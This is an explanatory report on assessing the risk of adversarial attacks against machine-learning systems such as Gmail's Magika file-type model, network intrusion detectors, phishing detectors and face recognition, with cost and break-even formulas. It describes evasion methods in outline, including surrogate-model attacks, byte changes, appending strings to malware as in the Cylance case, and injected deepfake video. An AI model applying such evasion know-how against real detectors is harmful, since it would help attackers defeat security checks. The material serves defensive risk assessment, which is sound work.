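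In an open system, such as the driving software OpenPilot or the language model GPT-2, the source code is public. An outsider can study how the parts fit together, run a copy and try out attacks on it as often as they like, without the owner of the deployed version seeing any of this.

Users of a closed system can't inspect its code or components, but they normally supply the input and see the output. Google Translate is free to use, for example, while other services charge a fee or limit the number of queries. An outsider has to learn about the system from pairs of inputs and outputs, and every query leaves a record with the owner.

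An invisible system works in the background, like spam detection on a social network or an intrusion detector on a company's network. Outsiders' actions affect its input, but they may never learn whether, when or why it reacted, or what changed as a result. A spammer whose post disappears can't be sure that a model was responsible, since the response may come late or depend on other systems too. Attacks that refine an input step by step using the model's answers therefore get little of the feedback they need. The 7.4% of respondents who let outsiders submit inputs but not see outputs run systems of roughly this kind.

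A system's category, such as open, closed or invisible, depends on the attacker. Every system is open to its own developers, and an intrusion detector that is invisible to most employees may be open or closed to the administrators who configure it. An assessor therefore has to specify the attacker before choosing a category, as when rating the window of opportunity in the vehicle standard.

### How knowledge gets out

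Attackers can learn far more about a closed or invisible system than its owner intends. If the owner started from a public pre-trained model, an attacker who works out which one can download it and study a model similar to the deployed one. When a product ships with a model inside, every buyer gets a copy. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of mobile apps in which 41% of those using machine learning did nothing to protect their models. A breach can expose a model that never left the owner's servers, and may take little skill. In Hou and colleagues' sample of Ollama services, 54% responded, without requiring a password, to a request to send a model elsewhere.

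An attacker who can't obtain the model may train a surrogate and prepare the attack on that. How well the attack then works against the original depends on how closely the two models match. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 72 models trained on three image tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. The models differed in image source, architecture and the balance between the two classes, so the attacker's model could match or differ from the victim's in eight combinations. In about 13,000 tests, attacks were mostly much weaker when the architectures differed, and a mismatch in class balance could also weaken them severely. One attack designed to transfer between models did far better, with a success rate near 100% in four of the eight combinations on one task. A real attacker doesn't know which combination applies, so can't tell in advance whether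 the surrogate is good enough.

### A malware detector at Google

Gmail uses a model called Magika in its malware checks. After a quick first scan, Magika identifies an attachment's file type so that the file goes to a scanner specialised in that type. If Magika gets the type wrong, the file goes to a scanner designed for other kinds of malware. Google had published Magika as open source, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that Gmail was running a version with the same parameters. Anyone could therefore get the exact model and prepare a white-box attack on part of a production system.

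With Google's permission, the researchers measured how often small changes to a file would mislead the model:

| What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The production parameters, if the file need not stay usable | 5 | 90% |
| The production parameters, if the file must stay usable | 13 | 90% |
| One surrogate, trained from a different random start | 10 | 35% |
| 512 surrogates, against the defence Google deployed | 50 | 20% |

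Success here means that Magika misjudged the file type. To show that such an error could defeat the whole chain of checks, the researchers also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. This worked only under particular conditions, because Gmail applies other checks too.

Retraining a published model and keeping the new version private protects it less than the 35% may suggest. When the attacker trained more surrogates and looked for changes that fooled all of them, success rose towards the level of an attack with the real parameters. Hiding which parts of a file the model reads also helped at first, but an attacker with enough surrogates succeeded more than 90% of the time. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a surrogate lets the attacker use time and equipment in place of confidential knowledge. An assessor who adds 11 points because the parameters are strictly confidential should therefore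 check whether an attack using a surrogate would add fewer points. The surrogates in this study were unusually good because the researchers knew the architecture and could collect some 20 million similar files.

The defence that Google deployed uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to scramble each input with a secret key before the model reads it. The researchers trained the model to work on the scrambled input and assumed that the attacker knows the whole procedure except the key. An attacker who obtained the key and the model would still succeed, and one who queried the deployed system directly would do better than one relying on surrogates. But Nasr and colleagues conclude that the open-source version no longer gives an attacker an advantage. They add that publishing Magika had benefits as well as drawbacks, because it let researchers find the weakness and develop the defence.

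### The case for assuming full knowledge

An old rule in cryptography is to keep only the key secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system must not require secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*). Claude Shannon later put it more briefly: "The enemy knows the system being used." Security specialists call the opposite approach, relying on a hidden design, security by obscurity.

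*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the rule to machine learning. It argues that nobody can reasonably expect a defence's workings to stay secret, so its designer should test it against an attacker who knows them. Another reason is that a defence that holds against someone with full knowledge also holds against someone with less, but the reverse isn't true. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrated attacks on seven published defences, says a convincing threat model should at least grant the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries. The Gmail results support this, because a test with one surrogate would have made the retrained model look much safer than it was.

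Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object to relying on the secrecy, partly because it also keeps out people who would report flaws. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity*", turn that objection into a mathematical model. Hackers choose which system to examine. Some report the flaws they find and others exploit them, and exploiting usually pays more. An open system costs nothing to examine and a closed one costs something. The chance of finding a flaw first depends on skill:

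Chance of being first = own skill weight ÷ total skill weight of everyone examining that system

Suppose a hacker has a 10% chance of being the first to find a flaw in a closed system, and examining the system costs $500. A hacker who would earn $1,000 for reporting the flaw can expect only $100 and stays away, while one who could sell it for $50,000 can expect $5,000 and goes ahead. Closed systems therefore attract a larger share of hostile hackers than open ones. Park and Park prove that when there are enough hackers and none can gain by switching targets, a closed system is more likely than an open one to have its flaw found first by someone who will exploit it.

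The result assumes that at least some of the well-meaning hackers can examine open systems at no cost, and Park and Park note that the proof doesn't carry over directly if everyone faces a small cost. For machine learning, the more important assumption is that reporting a flaw leads to a repair. A weakness that a model has learned often remains after it is discovered, and then it matters less who found it first. Gmail is a partial counterexample, since the report led to a defence that made the attack much harder.

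Simply hiding whether a model has a defence can also make it harder to attack. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) studied surrogate attacks on image classifiers with and without defences, and found that attackers did better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. This finding applies only to attacks prepared on a surrogate, and the paper notes that obscurity is often not enough on its own.

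### Testing a defence and choosing what to defend against

These arguments are mainly about how to test and design a defence, and they don't settle which attack an organisation should deal with first. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It says that white-box tests measure a defence most accurately, but that an unconstrained attacker can typically get past every defence and so is more useful for sanity checks than as a realistic threat. Apruzzese and colleagues note that most attackers can't observe the models in production systems directly and sometimes can't reach them at all. They want threat models to include the cost of an attack.

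If an assessor assumes full knowledge for every attack, the knowledge part of C is always 1. White-box and black-box evasion then look equally feasible, although Grosse and colleagues found the conditions for white-box evasion in 4.1% of cases and for black-box evasion in 34.6%. A firm could spend its budget defending against an attack that needs its unpublished parameters and neglect the risk from strangers' reviews that its chatbot reads.

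The opposite mistake is to treat a secret as permanent. The attack with printed glasses was rated Very Low while the model's parameters were secret, but Medium after the maker published them. An assessor can record both ratings, use the first while there is good reason to think outsiders have neither the parameters nor a good surrogate, and plan for the second. A firm can replace a stolen password in minutes, but if its model leaks, it has to train a new one, and attackers can still use the old one as a surrogate.

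## Practical obstacles and easier alternatives

An attacker who has a model's parameters and can send it inputs still has to make a laboratory result work against a real system. The altered input has to be possible outside the experiment, get past the rest of the system, and arrive before the developers change the model or someone notices the preparations. In the chain A × C × S, these obstacles mainly lower S, the chance of success, but they also discourage attempts, which lowers A.

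### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection system, in which a spammer has to get past four layers. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots, which makes it hard to send many queries quickly. The access layer looks for fake accounts and stolen logins. The activity layer looks for behaviour that ordinary users don't show, such as very fast posting. Only the application layer examines the content itself, for example with models that recognise nudity or hate speech. Researchers usually attack these models, and many papers treat a spam detector as a single model that reads a post and immediately accepts or blocks it.

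A blocked spammer normally can't tell which layer was responsible. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly fake may get a lower posting limit. A separate component then bans the account, removes the post, requires a CAPTCHA or does nothing for now, and even identical posts can get different responses.

In a hypothetical example, an altered image fools the content model 95% of the time, but only 10% of the spammer's posts get through the first three layers, so the success rate per post is 9.5%. A perfect image attack would raise that rate to 10%, while better accounts that doubled the share of posts getting through the first three layers would raise it to 19%.

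An assessor can't treat every extra component as protection, because more components also give attackers more targets. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on the step that prepares an image for the model. The model correctly labels the picture it receives, but that picture no longer shows what the original did. In another study, self-driving cars stopped for a flat "phantom" figure of a person because their developers had made them cautious about human shapes.

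Attacks in the physical world depend on further conditions. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, discuss an attack on voice verification that appears to need a room of known size and contents and a set distance between speaker and microphone. They also discuss a printed patch, worn on a hat, that is meant to defeat face recognition. The patch worked much less well on models other than the one it was designed for, and anyone watching could tell that the wearer was trying to hide something.

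### Query counts and human effort

Researchers often measure the cost of an attack by the number of queries it takes. A 2021 competition shows how misleading this can be. Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that they still looked the same in a browser but evaded seven detectors, which returned a score for every page they received. Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they had used. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the dates of their submissions:

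| Place | Queries | First and last submission | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Days 31 and 42 | Two people with extensive expertise |
| 2nd | 343 | Days 31 and 41 | Unknown |
| 3rd | 608 | Days 5 and 12 | One person |
| 4th | 9,982 | Days 17 and 42 | Automated, probably little human work |

The two winners used about half as many queries as the person in third place but may have spent far more time. If both worked on all 42 days, they would have spent 84 person-days, compared with 12 for third place. Apruzzese and colleagues call this an eightfold increase, but the figures give a factor of seven. That factor is a maximum because nobody recorded how much the winners worked before day 31.

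The rules rewarded using fewer queries, and from day 12 the other teams knew they had to use fewer than 608. A real attacker would try to save queries only if the system limited them. On the vehicle standard's time scale, an attack that takes 12 days scores 4 points and one that takes 42 days scores 17. An assessor should rate the 12-day attack if the detector allows 1,000 queries. If the detector blocks attackers after 400, only the top two teams' methods would still work, and the higher score may be justified.

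Most papers contain little information about this kind of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used images as test data, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five included experiments on a real machine-learning system. Although 57% tried to measure the cost of an attack or defence, they often left out people's time and expertise, and 27% didn't mention economics. The review predates most research on attacks against chatbots, so these shares may not hold for newer work.

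### Network intrusion detection

A network intrusion detection system watches traffic and alerts administrators to signs of an attack. Software usually summarises each flow, an exchange of packets between two machines, as a list of features such as its duration, the number of packets and their sizes. A model then classifies the flow from these features. In most experiments, researchers alter the features directly. A real attacker can only change the packets, and the software then calculates the features from them.

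elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a study first posted in 2023, explain why this is difficult. Some features can only be 0 or 1, and others depend on the victim's replies. If the attacker puts a false length in a packet's header, the receiving machine discards the packet. If the attacker rewrites the contents, the malicious command inside may stop working. Features also depend on each other: as *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out, the bytes per packet have to agree with the number of packets. Phishers have more freedom, because they build the page themselves and control most features of its address.

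For these reasons, *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) concludes that success rates from altered features systematically overestimate what real traffic can achieve. Even altered packets can lose effectiveness. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that this happened to one type of altered traffic after the researchers saved it to a file and read it back in.

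Feedback is scarce too. Outsiders don't see the system's alerts, and *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) notes that frequent probing can easily trigger them. elShehaby and Matrawy found three approaches that might still work, each with a drawback:

- An attacker can pad packets with random bytes. This takes no knowledge of the model, but it can backfire and make the traffic easier to detect.
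- An attacker can infer the system's reactions from response times, processor use or dropped packets. These signals also vary with network load, and watching them for long raises the risk of discovery.
- An attacker can train a surrogate on intercepted traffic. The study that did this gave the attacker half of the target's training data, which an outsider is unlikely to get.

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested the effect of retraining. They built three detectors, retrained them daily on a public dataset of traffic, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the models on the first day. Attacks launched that day greatly reduced the detectors' accuracy. When the attacker used the same knowledge one day later, after a single retraining, all three detectors were more than 90% accurate. They stayed at about that level on the following day, although none of the retraining data contained examples of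 the attacks.

The test covered only three days, and the attacker altered features instead of packets. An attacker may also find changes that work despite retraining, as happened in the Gmail study when the researchers used many surrogates. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that daily retraining reduces S to nearly zero.

In May 2026 the same two researchers published *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, which tests about 2,200 model configurations. A gradient-based attack uses the model's parameters to calculate which small changes to the input would most increase the model's error. The researchers again assumed that the attacker has full knowledge, which they call highly unrealistic for a deployed detector. The strongest attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against a simple network with one hidden layer and 30 features, but more than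 50% of the time against deeper networks specially trained to resist such attacks.

That low rate may be misleading. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of it to gradient masking, in which the network's gradients give the attack little information about which way to change the input. Another method may still find the weakness, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed for several earlier defences.

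*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) maintains that evasion remains achievable despite the constraints on traffic. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack that alters packets as the attacker sends them and that evaded most of the tested classifiers at least 64.2% of the time. But it adds that recent attacks that avoid querying the target need training data resembling the victim's traffic.

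An assessor should rate random padding and gradient-based evasion separately. Padding takes almost no effort, but its success is unpredictable. Gradient-based evasion works better in experiments but depends on knowledge that few outsiders have.

### Tracing the 33% figure

Raff and colleagues give a much-simplified measure of how much imperfect knowledge lowers an attacker's success rate. They write that attacks succeed at most 33% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 100% when the attacker knows everything. They cite *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021).

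In that study of image classifiers, the attacker can't query the target, so they prepare the attack on a surrogate with the same architecture. Richards and colleagues varied how many classes and training images the two models shared. Their text mentions one result of 35%, for models that shared half their classes and three quarters of the images in those classes. The figures 33% and 100% do not appear in the text.

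They also measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy. Suppose a model labels 70% of unaltered images correctly, and an attack fools it on half of those. Accuracy drops by 35 percentage points, even though the attack succeeded on 50% of the images it could have changed from right to wrong. An attack that succeeded on all of them would lower accuracy by only 70 points, so these figures aren't directly comparable with success rates, which can reach 100%.

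The more useful finding is that success was hard to predict. On one set of images, attacks tended to be more successful when the models shared more training images (a correlation of 0.81), but on a similar set they tended to be less successful (−0.43). Results also varied more between runs when the models had fewer classes in common. This unpredictability matters because the attacker in the study has only one chance, and a failure would alert the defender. Richards and colleagues then designed a version of the attack that gave steadier results, so even this uncertainty may not last.

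An assessor can conclude from the study that imperfect knowledge often lowers S, but shouldn't treat 33% as an upper limit, because the attack designed to transfer between models sometimes did far better in the earlier surrogate study with cats and dogs.

### The test of the easier alternative

Some attacks would work but make little sense for the attacker. Raff and colleagues give the example of someone who alters a medical scan so that a model misses a cancer or reports one that isn't there. The attacker would have to get into the hospital's systems and change the image unnoticed, and anyone who can do that could more easily change the diagnosis in the patient's record. Similarly, malware authors can use widely available "packing" tools to hide a program's contents from antivirus software, so they have little need to calculate changes that would evade detection. Raff and colleagues give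 low ratings to attacks with full knowledge for the same reason.

To apply the test, an assessor states the outcome the attacker wants, such as a false diagnosis, and lists the access needed to attack the model. The assessor then asks how else someone with that access could get the same outcome, and compares the money, time, skill and risk of getting caught. If another way is better on all of these, few people will choose to attack the model, and A is low.

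A low value of A for one attack doesn't make the patient safer. The chance of a false diagnosis may be just as high as before, but more of it comes from changes to the record, so the hospital should spend its money on protecting the record.

Attacking the model can become the easier option when the alternative is better guarded. A hospital might log and review every change to a patient's record but accept scanner images without checking whether anyone has altered them. Some attackers may not have the alternative at all. A clinic that sends scans to an insurer, for example, can alter its own images but can't edit the insurer's records.

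The number of repetitions matters as well. Suppose an attack on the model costs F to develop and m for each use, while the alternative costs a each time, and a is greater than m. The attack on the model is cheaper overall once the number of uses n satisfies:

n > F ÷ (a − m)

In an invented example, an attack on the model costs $20,000 to develop and $1 per altered image, while altering a record costs $50 each time. The attack on the model becomes cheaper overall from the 409th use. A fraudster with one claim would therefore alter the record, and one with thousands would attack the model.

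This holds only if the attack keeps working. In a 2022 discussion reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, bet that his company would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale. In his view, the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable pattern. If the defender in the example blocks the attack after 300 uses, the attacker never recovers the development cost.

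Raff and colleagues don't regard the test as a reason to ignore attacks on models. Hostile states can try many approaches at once, and banks offer rewards large enough to justify a difficult attack. Raff and colleagues also expect that if a company improves only its conventional security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option.

### Measuring effort and cost

Comparing an attack with its alternatives requires a measure of difficulty. *RMF* (Schröder and Breier, 2024) records damage and effort separately. In its case study, an attacker plants a backdoor in a street-sign classifier by altering half of its training images, and accuracy falls from 94% to 6%. The damage score combines accuracy and three related measures, each subtracted from 1, so a higher score means a worse result for the owner.

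| Measure of effort | Result |
|---|---|
| Steps to complete | 21 |
| Time, including training | 1,037 seconds |
| Processor use | 9% |
| Graphics memory | 8.1 GB |

Schröder and Breier keep these measures separate because they found no common unit for steps, seconds and hardware. The measurements can be used to compare two attacks run on the same computer, but they leave out much of the practical difficulty. The attack takes only seventeen minutes on a desktop computer, but the timing starts when the attacker can already alter half of the training images, and gaining that access would be the hard part for most outsiders. The paper's damage score of 4.62 also needs correcting, because its four measures add up to 3.89 and could not total more than 4.

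*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, March 2026) instead assigns cost units to each change an attacker could make. It describes a website by 30 features, each rated suspicious, neutral or legitimate. A change that a phisher can make within a day counts as one unit, and a change that takes weeks counts as four.

| Type of feature | Suspicious to neutral | Suspicious to legitimate |
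|---|---|---|
| Surface, such as links and the security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Domain registration and search listing | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure, such as domain age and traffic | 4 | 8 |

For each phishing page that a detector catches, a search finds the cheapest set of changes that would make the detector accept it:

Cheapest evasion = lowest total cost of changes after which the detector rates the page legitimate

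Allagan and colleagues tested four kinds of model, with accuracies from 92.7% to 96.5%. The median minimum cost of evasion was 2 units for all four. For each model, three surface features accounted for more than 80% of the changes. The more accurate models did not have a higher median evasion cost, because all of them relied on features that phishers can change at low cost.

This limit arises because, if at least half of the detected pages can pass after a single change costing c, the median cost of evasion can't be higher than c, whatever model the defender chooses. To raise the median, the defender has to stop relying on easily faked features or make them harder to fake. Allagan and colleagues tried a set of eight features based mainly on infrastructure and assumed that phishers couldn't make infrastructure features look fully legitimate. Three of the models then caught 17–19% of the pages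 whatever changes the phisher made within the budget. For the other pages, the median cost of evasion was still 2, because the set included the security certificate, which a phisher can get for free.

The effort assigned to each change is an assumption, and the test data, from 2015, predate many of the signals that current detectors use. Doubling the effort assigned to surface changes doubled the median to 4, so the exact number means little. There is better evidence for the ranking of changes by effort. Allagan and colleagues cite research in which the median phishing campaign lasted less than 21 hours, too short for a phisher to build up a domain's age or traffic. In the logs of a commercial phishing detector, Apruzzese and colleagues likewise found attackers making easy changes, such as blurring and cropping logos.

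Query limits made little difference. With only 50 queries per page, the share of pages that a phisher with 2 units couldn't disguise rose by at most 8 percentage points. Under the vehicle standard, a change that takes less than a day scores 0 for elapsed time, and one that takes several weeks scores at least 4. An assessor can therefore use the same time estimates in either method.

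## Crossing attack type with attacker knowledge

A company with dozens of models may want a quicker way to sort attacks than measuring the effort each one takes. Raff and colleagues offer one in the same paper that proposed the test of the easier alternative (first posted in 2023 and published in revised form in 2025). They cross three types of attack with three levels of attacker knowledge and assess each of the nine combinations. They ask when a company needs a hardened model (one trained to resist attacks) and conclude that most companies have no immediate need for one.

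### The grid and its verdicts

The words in brackets are their estimates of how often each attack would occur.

| Attack type | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic (near zero) | Unrealistic (near zero) | Impractical (near zero) |
| Model inversion and model stealing | Solvable (low) | Solvable (low) | Impractical (near zero) |
| Evasion | Realistic (low) | Realistic (medium) | Impractical (near zero) |

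"Realistic" means that an attacker can reasonably expect to succeed and that a hardened model would be an important defence. Evasion is rated realistic because it needs little information. An attacker can submit inputs through an ordinary interface, watch the results and improve the attack step by step. Many image-recognition systems also start from well-known public models, so outsiders can guess some of their details.

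"Solvable" means the attack is feasible but the owner has a good remedy other than hardening. For attacks that reveal training data, the remedy is differential privacy, which adds carefully measured randomness so the results disclose little about any single record. The US Census Bureau, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft have all used it. Raff and colleagues concede that differential privacy only slows down model stealing. For that attack, they rely mainly on the argument that a thief would find it easier to build their own model.

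They call poisoning "unrealistic" because they think it is unlikely unless the owner is negligent. Owners can check who labels their data and go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong, and an attacker who has to alter a lot of data could probably do more harm in another way. "Impractical" means the information an attack requires would take too many resources to obtain. They call all white-box attacks impractical because anyone who knows that much about a company's systems probably has an easier way to cause the same harm.

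Raff and colleagues write that they inferred the values from each scenario and "our judgment". None of these verdicts comes from measured attack rates. The 2025 version adds that the verdicts apply to an average company and that an attack rated impractical may be a realistic concern for a particular company.

The estimates of "near zero" need particular care. Raff and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying an attack's frequency by its cost. For poisoning, they put the cost at "large" and the frequency at near zero, and conclude that the risk is near zero too. That follows only if the frequency is low enough to offset the cost. If a model makes 100 million predictions a year and one in a million is an attack, the owner faces 100 attacks a year. Measuring frequency as a share of predictions also works poorly for poisoning, because one successful attack can affect every later prediction.

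### When a hardened model pays for itself

Raff and colleagues estimate that hardening a model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. A hardened model is also usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, because it does not rely on weak patterns that improve predictions but that an attacker can exploit. The company therefore has to work out how much accuracy loss it can accept.

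In this calculation, A is the accuracy of the ordinary model (and not the chance of an attempt, as in A × C × S), and z is the accuracy lost through hardening. The share of inputs that are attacks is p. An ordinary error costs c_n, and a successful attack costs c_a. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. In their equation, attacks on the hardened model succeed only as often as it makes mistakes on ordinary inputs. The average cost per input is then:

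Ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p

Hardened model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z)

Setting the two equal and cancelling the terms they share leaves:

c_a·p·A = z(c_n(1 − p) + c_a·p)

The greatest accuracy loss at which hardening still breaks even is therefore:

z* = A·p·c_a ÷ (c_n(1 − p) + c_a·p)

The general equation printed in the paper can't be used as it stands, because one of its terms lacks a factor of z. The result that Raff and colleagues give for equal costs, z* = A·p, is correct. For an ordinary model with 95% accuracy, the formula gives:

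| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary error | Tolerable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Equal | 0.95 percentage points |
| 1% | 100 times | About 48 percentage points |
| 0.01% | 100 times | About 0.94 percentage points |

In the first case, the hardened model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. In the second, it could be wrong on more than half of ordinary inputs and still break even, because the few attacks would do about as much damage as getting every ordinary input wrong. Raff and colleagues mention fraudulent loans as an example of such unequal damage. A lender can often recover money from an honest borrower who should have been refused, but not from a fraudster who has moved it abroad.

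The third case differs from the second only in how common attacks are, yet its tolerable loss is about fifty times smaller. An assessor who knows only that attacks are "rare" can't tell whether hardening is worthwhile.

Raff and colleagues also conclude that hardening helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but their equation implies the opposite. A is in the numerator, so the tolerable loss grows as the ordinary model gets more accurate.

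### Hardened models that still fail

Real hardened models don't resist attacks as well as this calculation assumes. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) calculated a similar break-even point in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, using the published accuracy of two image classifiers. Hardening had lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. If all errors are equally harmful, the hardened model was the better choice only when attacks made up more than about 17% of inputs. For the same loss of accuracy, Raff and colleagues' formula gives a break-even point of about 8%.

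The gap arises because the hardened model still got many attacked images wrong. The 17% figure implies that hardening raised accuracy on attacked images by about 39 percentage points, while Raff and colleagues' assumptions would make it 87. If d stands for the drop in the share of attacks that succeed, the break-even condition becomes:

z* = d·p·c_a ÷ (c_n(1 − p))

In the chain A × C × S, d is the amount by which hardening lowers S. A defender can measure d by attacking both the hardened and the unhardened model. When d is 0.39, the three tolerable losses in the table fall to about 0.4, 39 and 0.4 points.

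The share of attacks, p, is harder to pin down because attackers respond to what the defender does. Samsinger and colleagues treat the two sides as players in a game. Once an attacker has paid the cost of getting started, another attempt is worthwhile if:

Success rate > (cost per attempt + penalty for failure) ÷ (gain from success + penalty for failure)

Suppose that an attempt costs $1, success brings $100 and failure has no penalty. The attacker will continue as long as more than 1% of attempts succeed. A hardened model that cut the success rate from 90% to 50% would prevent a lot of harm but would not deter this attacker. If each failure also cost the attacker $400, for example through the loss of a valuable account, the threshold would rise to about 80%, and the same hardened model would make the attack unprofitable.

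Samsinger and colleagues think attackers currently face almost no penalty, so attacking is worthwhile even if success is unlikely. They conclude that the most influential factor in practice may be the largest share of inputs that attackers can control. A company that has seen few attacks so far should therefore also consider how many it could face if someone found a profitable method.

### Adding the cost of training

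Let D be the extra cost of training the hardened model and N the number of predictions it makes before the company has to train it again. Under Raff and colleagues' assumptions, hardening pays if:

N × (A·p·c_a − z(c_n(1 − p) + c_a·p)) > D

The paper's own version subtracts the cost of attacks on the hardened model when it should add it, but its result for equal costs is again correct.

In an invented example, hardening a model costs $1 million, an ordinary error costs $1 and a successful attack costs $100. The ordinary model is 95% accurate and the hardened one 93%. If 1% of inputs are attacks, the hardened model saves about 91 cents per prediction and pays for itself after 1.1 million predictions. If 0.01% are attacks, it loses about a cent per prediction and never pays for itself. If hardening lowered accuracy by only half a point, the model would break even at that attack rate after roughly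 225 million predictions, which might suit a large email provider but not a regional bank.

In the Gmail study, Nasr and colleagues tried to harden Magika, the model that identifies file types, by training it on altered files as well. The original model was 99% accurate on unaltered files. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes lowered this to 97%, and training against 15 bytes to below 90%. By Raff and colleagues' formula, hardening that loses two points of accuracy breaks even when about 2% of files are attacks, if an attack costs the same as an error on an unaltered file. If an attack costs 100 times as much, it breaks even at about one file in 4,900.

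Even that would not have been worthwhile, because nearly all attacks succeeded again once an attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered. Google instead chose a defence that scrambles each file with a secret key, which adds less than a microsecond per file and reduces accuracy only slightly. This moved the attack out of the grid's white-box column, so Google didn't need a model that could withstand a fully informed attacker.

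### Evasion without inside knowledge

Raff and colleagues compare the grid with eight published cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The only grey-box case concerns a spam filter made by the security company Proofpoint. The filter wrote data into the emails it processed. Outsiders used this data to train a surrogate model, then used the surrogate to prepare messages that evaded the real filter.

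The grid rates grey-box evasion as "realistic", but Raff and colleagues consider that the Proofpoint attack needed no particular remedy, such as a hardened model, because it left other parts of Proofpoint's detection system untouched. They cite Proofpoint's own advisory for this and don't report how much spam got past the whole system, so an assessor can't tell whether the other layers stopped nearly all of the altered messages or hardly any. Removing the data from the emails would also have made the surrogate harder to train.

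In a black-box attack in China, criminals got past the face recognition on a government tax platform. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, they bought personal information and high-definition photographs on an online black market. They used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. A modified phone then sent the platform one of these videos instead of the picture from its camera. Prosecutors charged two people, who had been operating since 2018.

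Raff and colleagues write that the criminals fraudulently obtained $77 million. According to the South China Morning Post, however, the group's shell company issued clients fake tax invoices worth 500 million yuan ($76.2 million). The group itself presumably earned much less, though still millions of yuan by the newspaper's account. An assessor who treated the invoices' value as the criminals' reward would overstate their motive. Estimating the government's loss would require knowing how much tax the invoices helped people evade.

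The criminals needed no knowledge of the model, which supports the verdict "realistic". But a hardened face-recognition model would probably have made little difference, because the videos showed the right face for each stolen identity. The platform's mistake was to accept a video that didn't come from a camera. In the break-even formula, d would be close to zero, so no loss of accuracy would be worth accepting. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints or, better, registration in person and a cryptographic key for each user.

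The technique is still in use. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports a new MITRE ATLAS case in which testers from the biometrics firm iProov got past remote identity checks in a test environment, using widely available face-swapping tools and software that imitates a camera.

### White-box attacks on products that anyone can buy

In one case, Raff and colleagues do recommend a hardened model. The antivirus product Cylance used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless, with an extra mechanism to stop it from blocking certain harmless programs. In 2019 researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found a set of text strings that made the network rate a file as harmless. Anyone could then disguise existing malware by adding the strings to the end of the file.

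The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85% of the malicious files tested, while Cylance's internal tests gave 50%. The note concludes that an attacker would need little effort in either case. Once experts had found the strings, using them took almost no expertise. On the vehicle standard's scale, the published attack would score close to 0 points, giving it a feasibility rating of High.

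BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, replied that the technique bypassed only one component of the product and only in certain circumstances. It announced a fix within three days of the disclosure. Engineers added checks for tampering, trained the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. According to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), it later asked an outside laboratory, SE Labs, to test the result.

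The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published strings and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering. That was a prediction based on similar models in other fields, and the note cites no successful attack on the repaired product. The center advised users to add other layers of detection.

Raff and colleagues explain the exception by noting that antivirus companies sell to home users, so anyone can take the product apart. They find hardening most useful when customers receive the model itself or when a breach has already exposed the model or its data. In another of their cases, a badly configured web service left a facial-recognition service's training data and code open to anyone. They call hardening a secondary defence there, since better basic security would have prevented the exposure.

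These exceptions are broad enough to change how an assessor should read the white-box column. The rating "impractical" assumes that full knowledge of the system is hard to get. But an attacker can get it by buying a shipped product and doing some skilled work, or for free if the model is openly released, like Magika.

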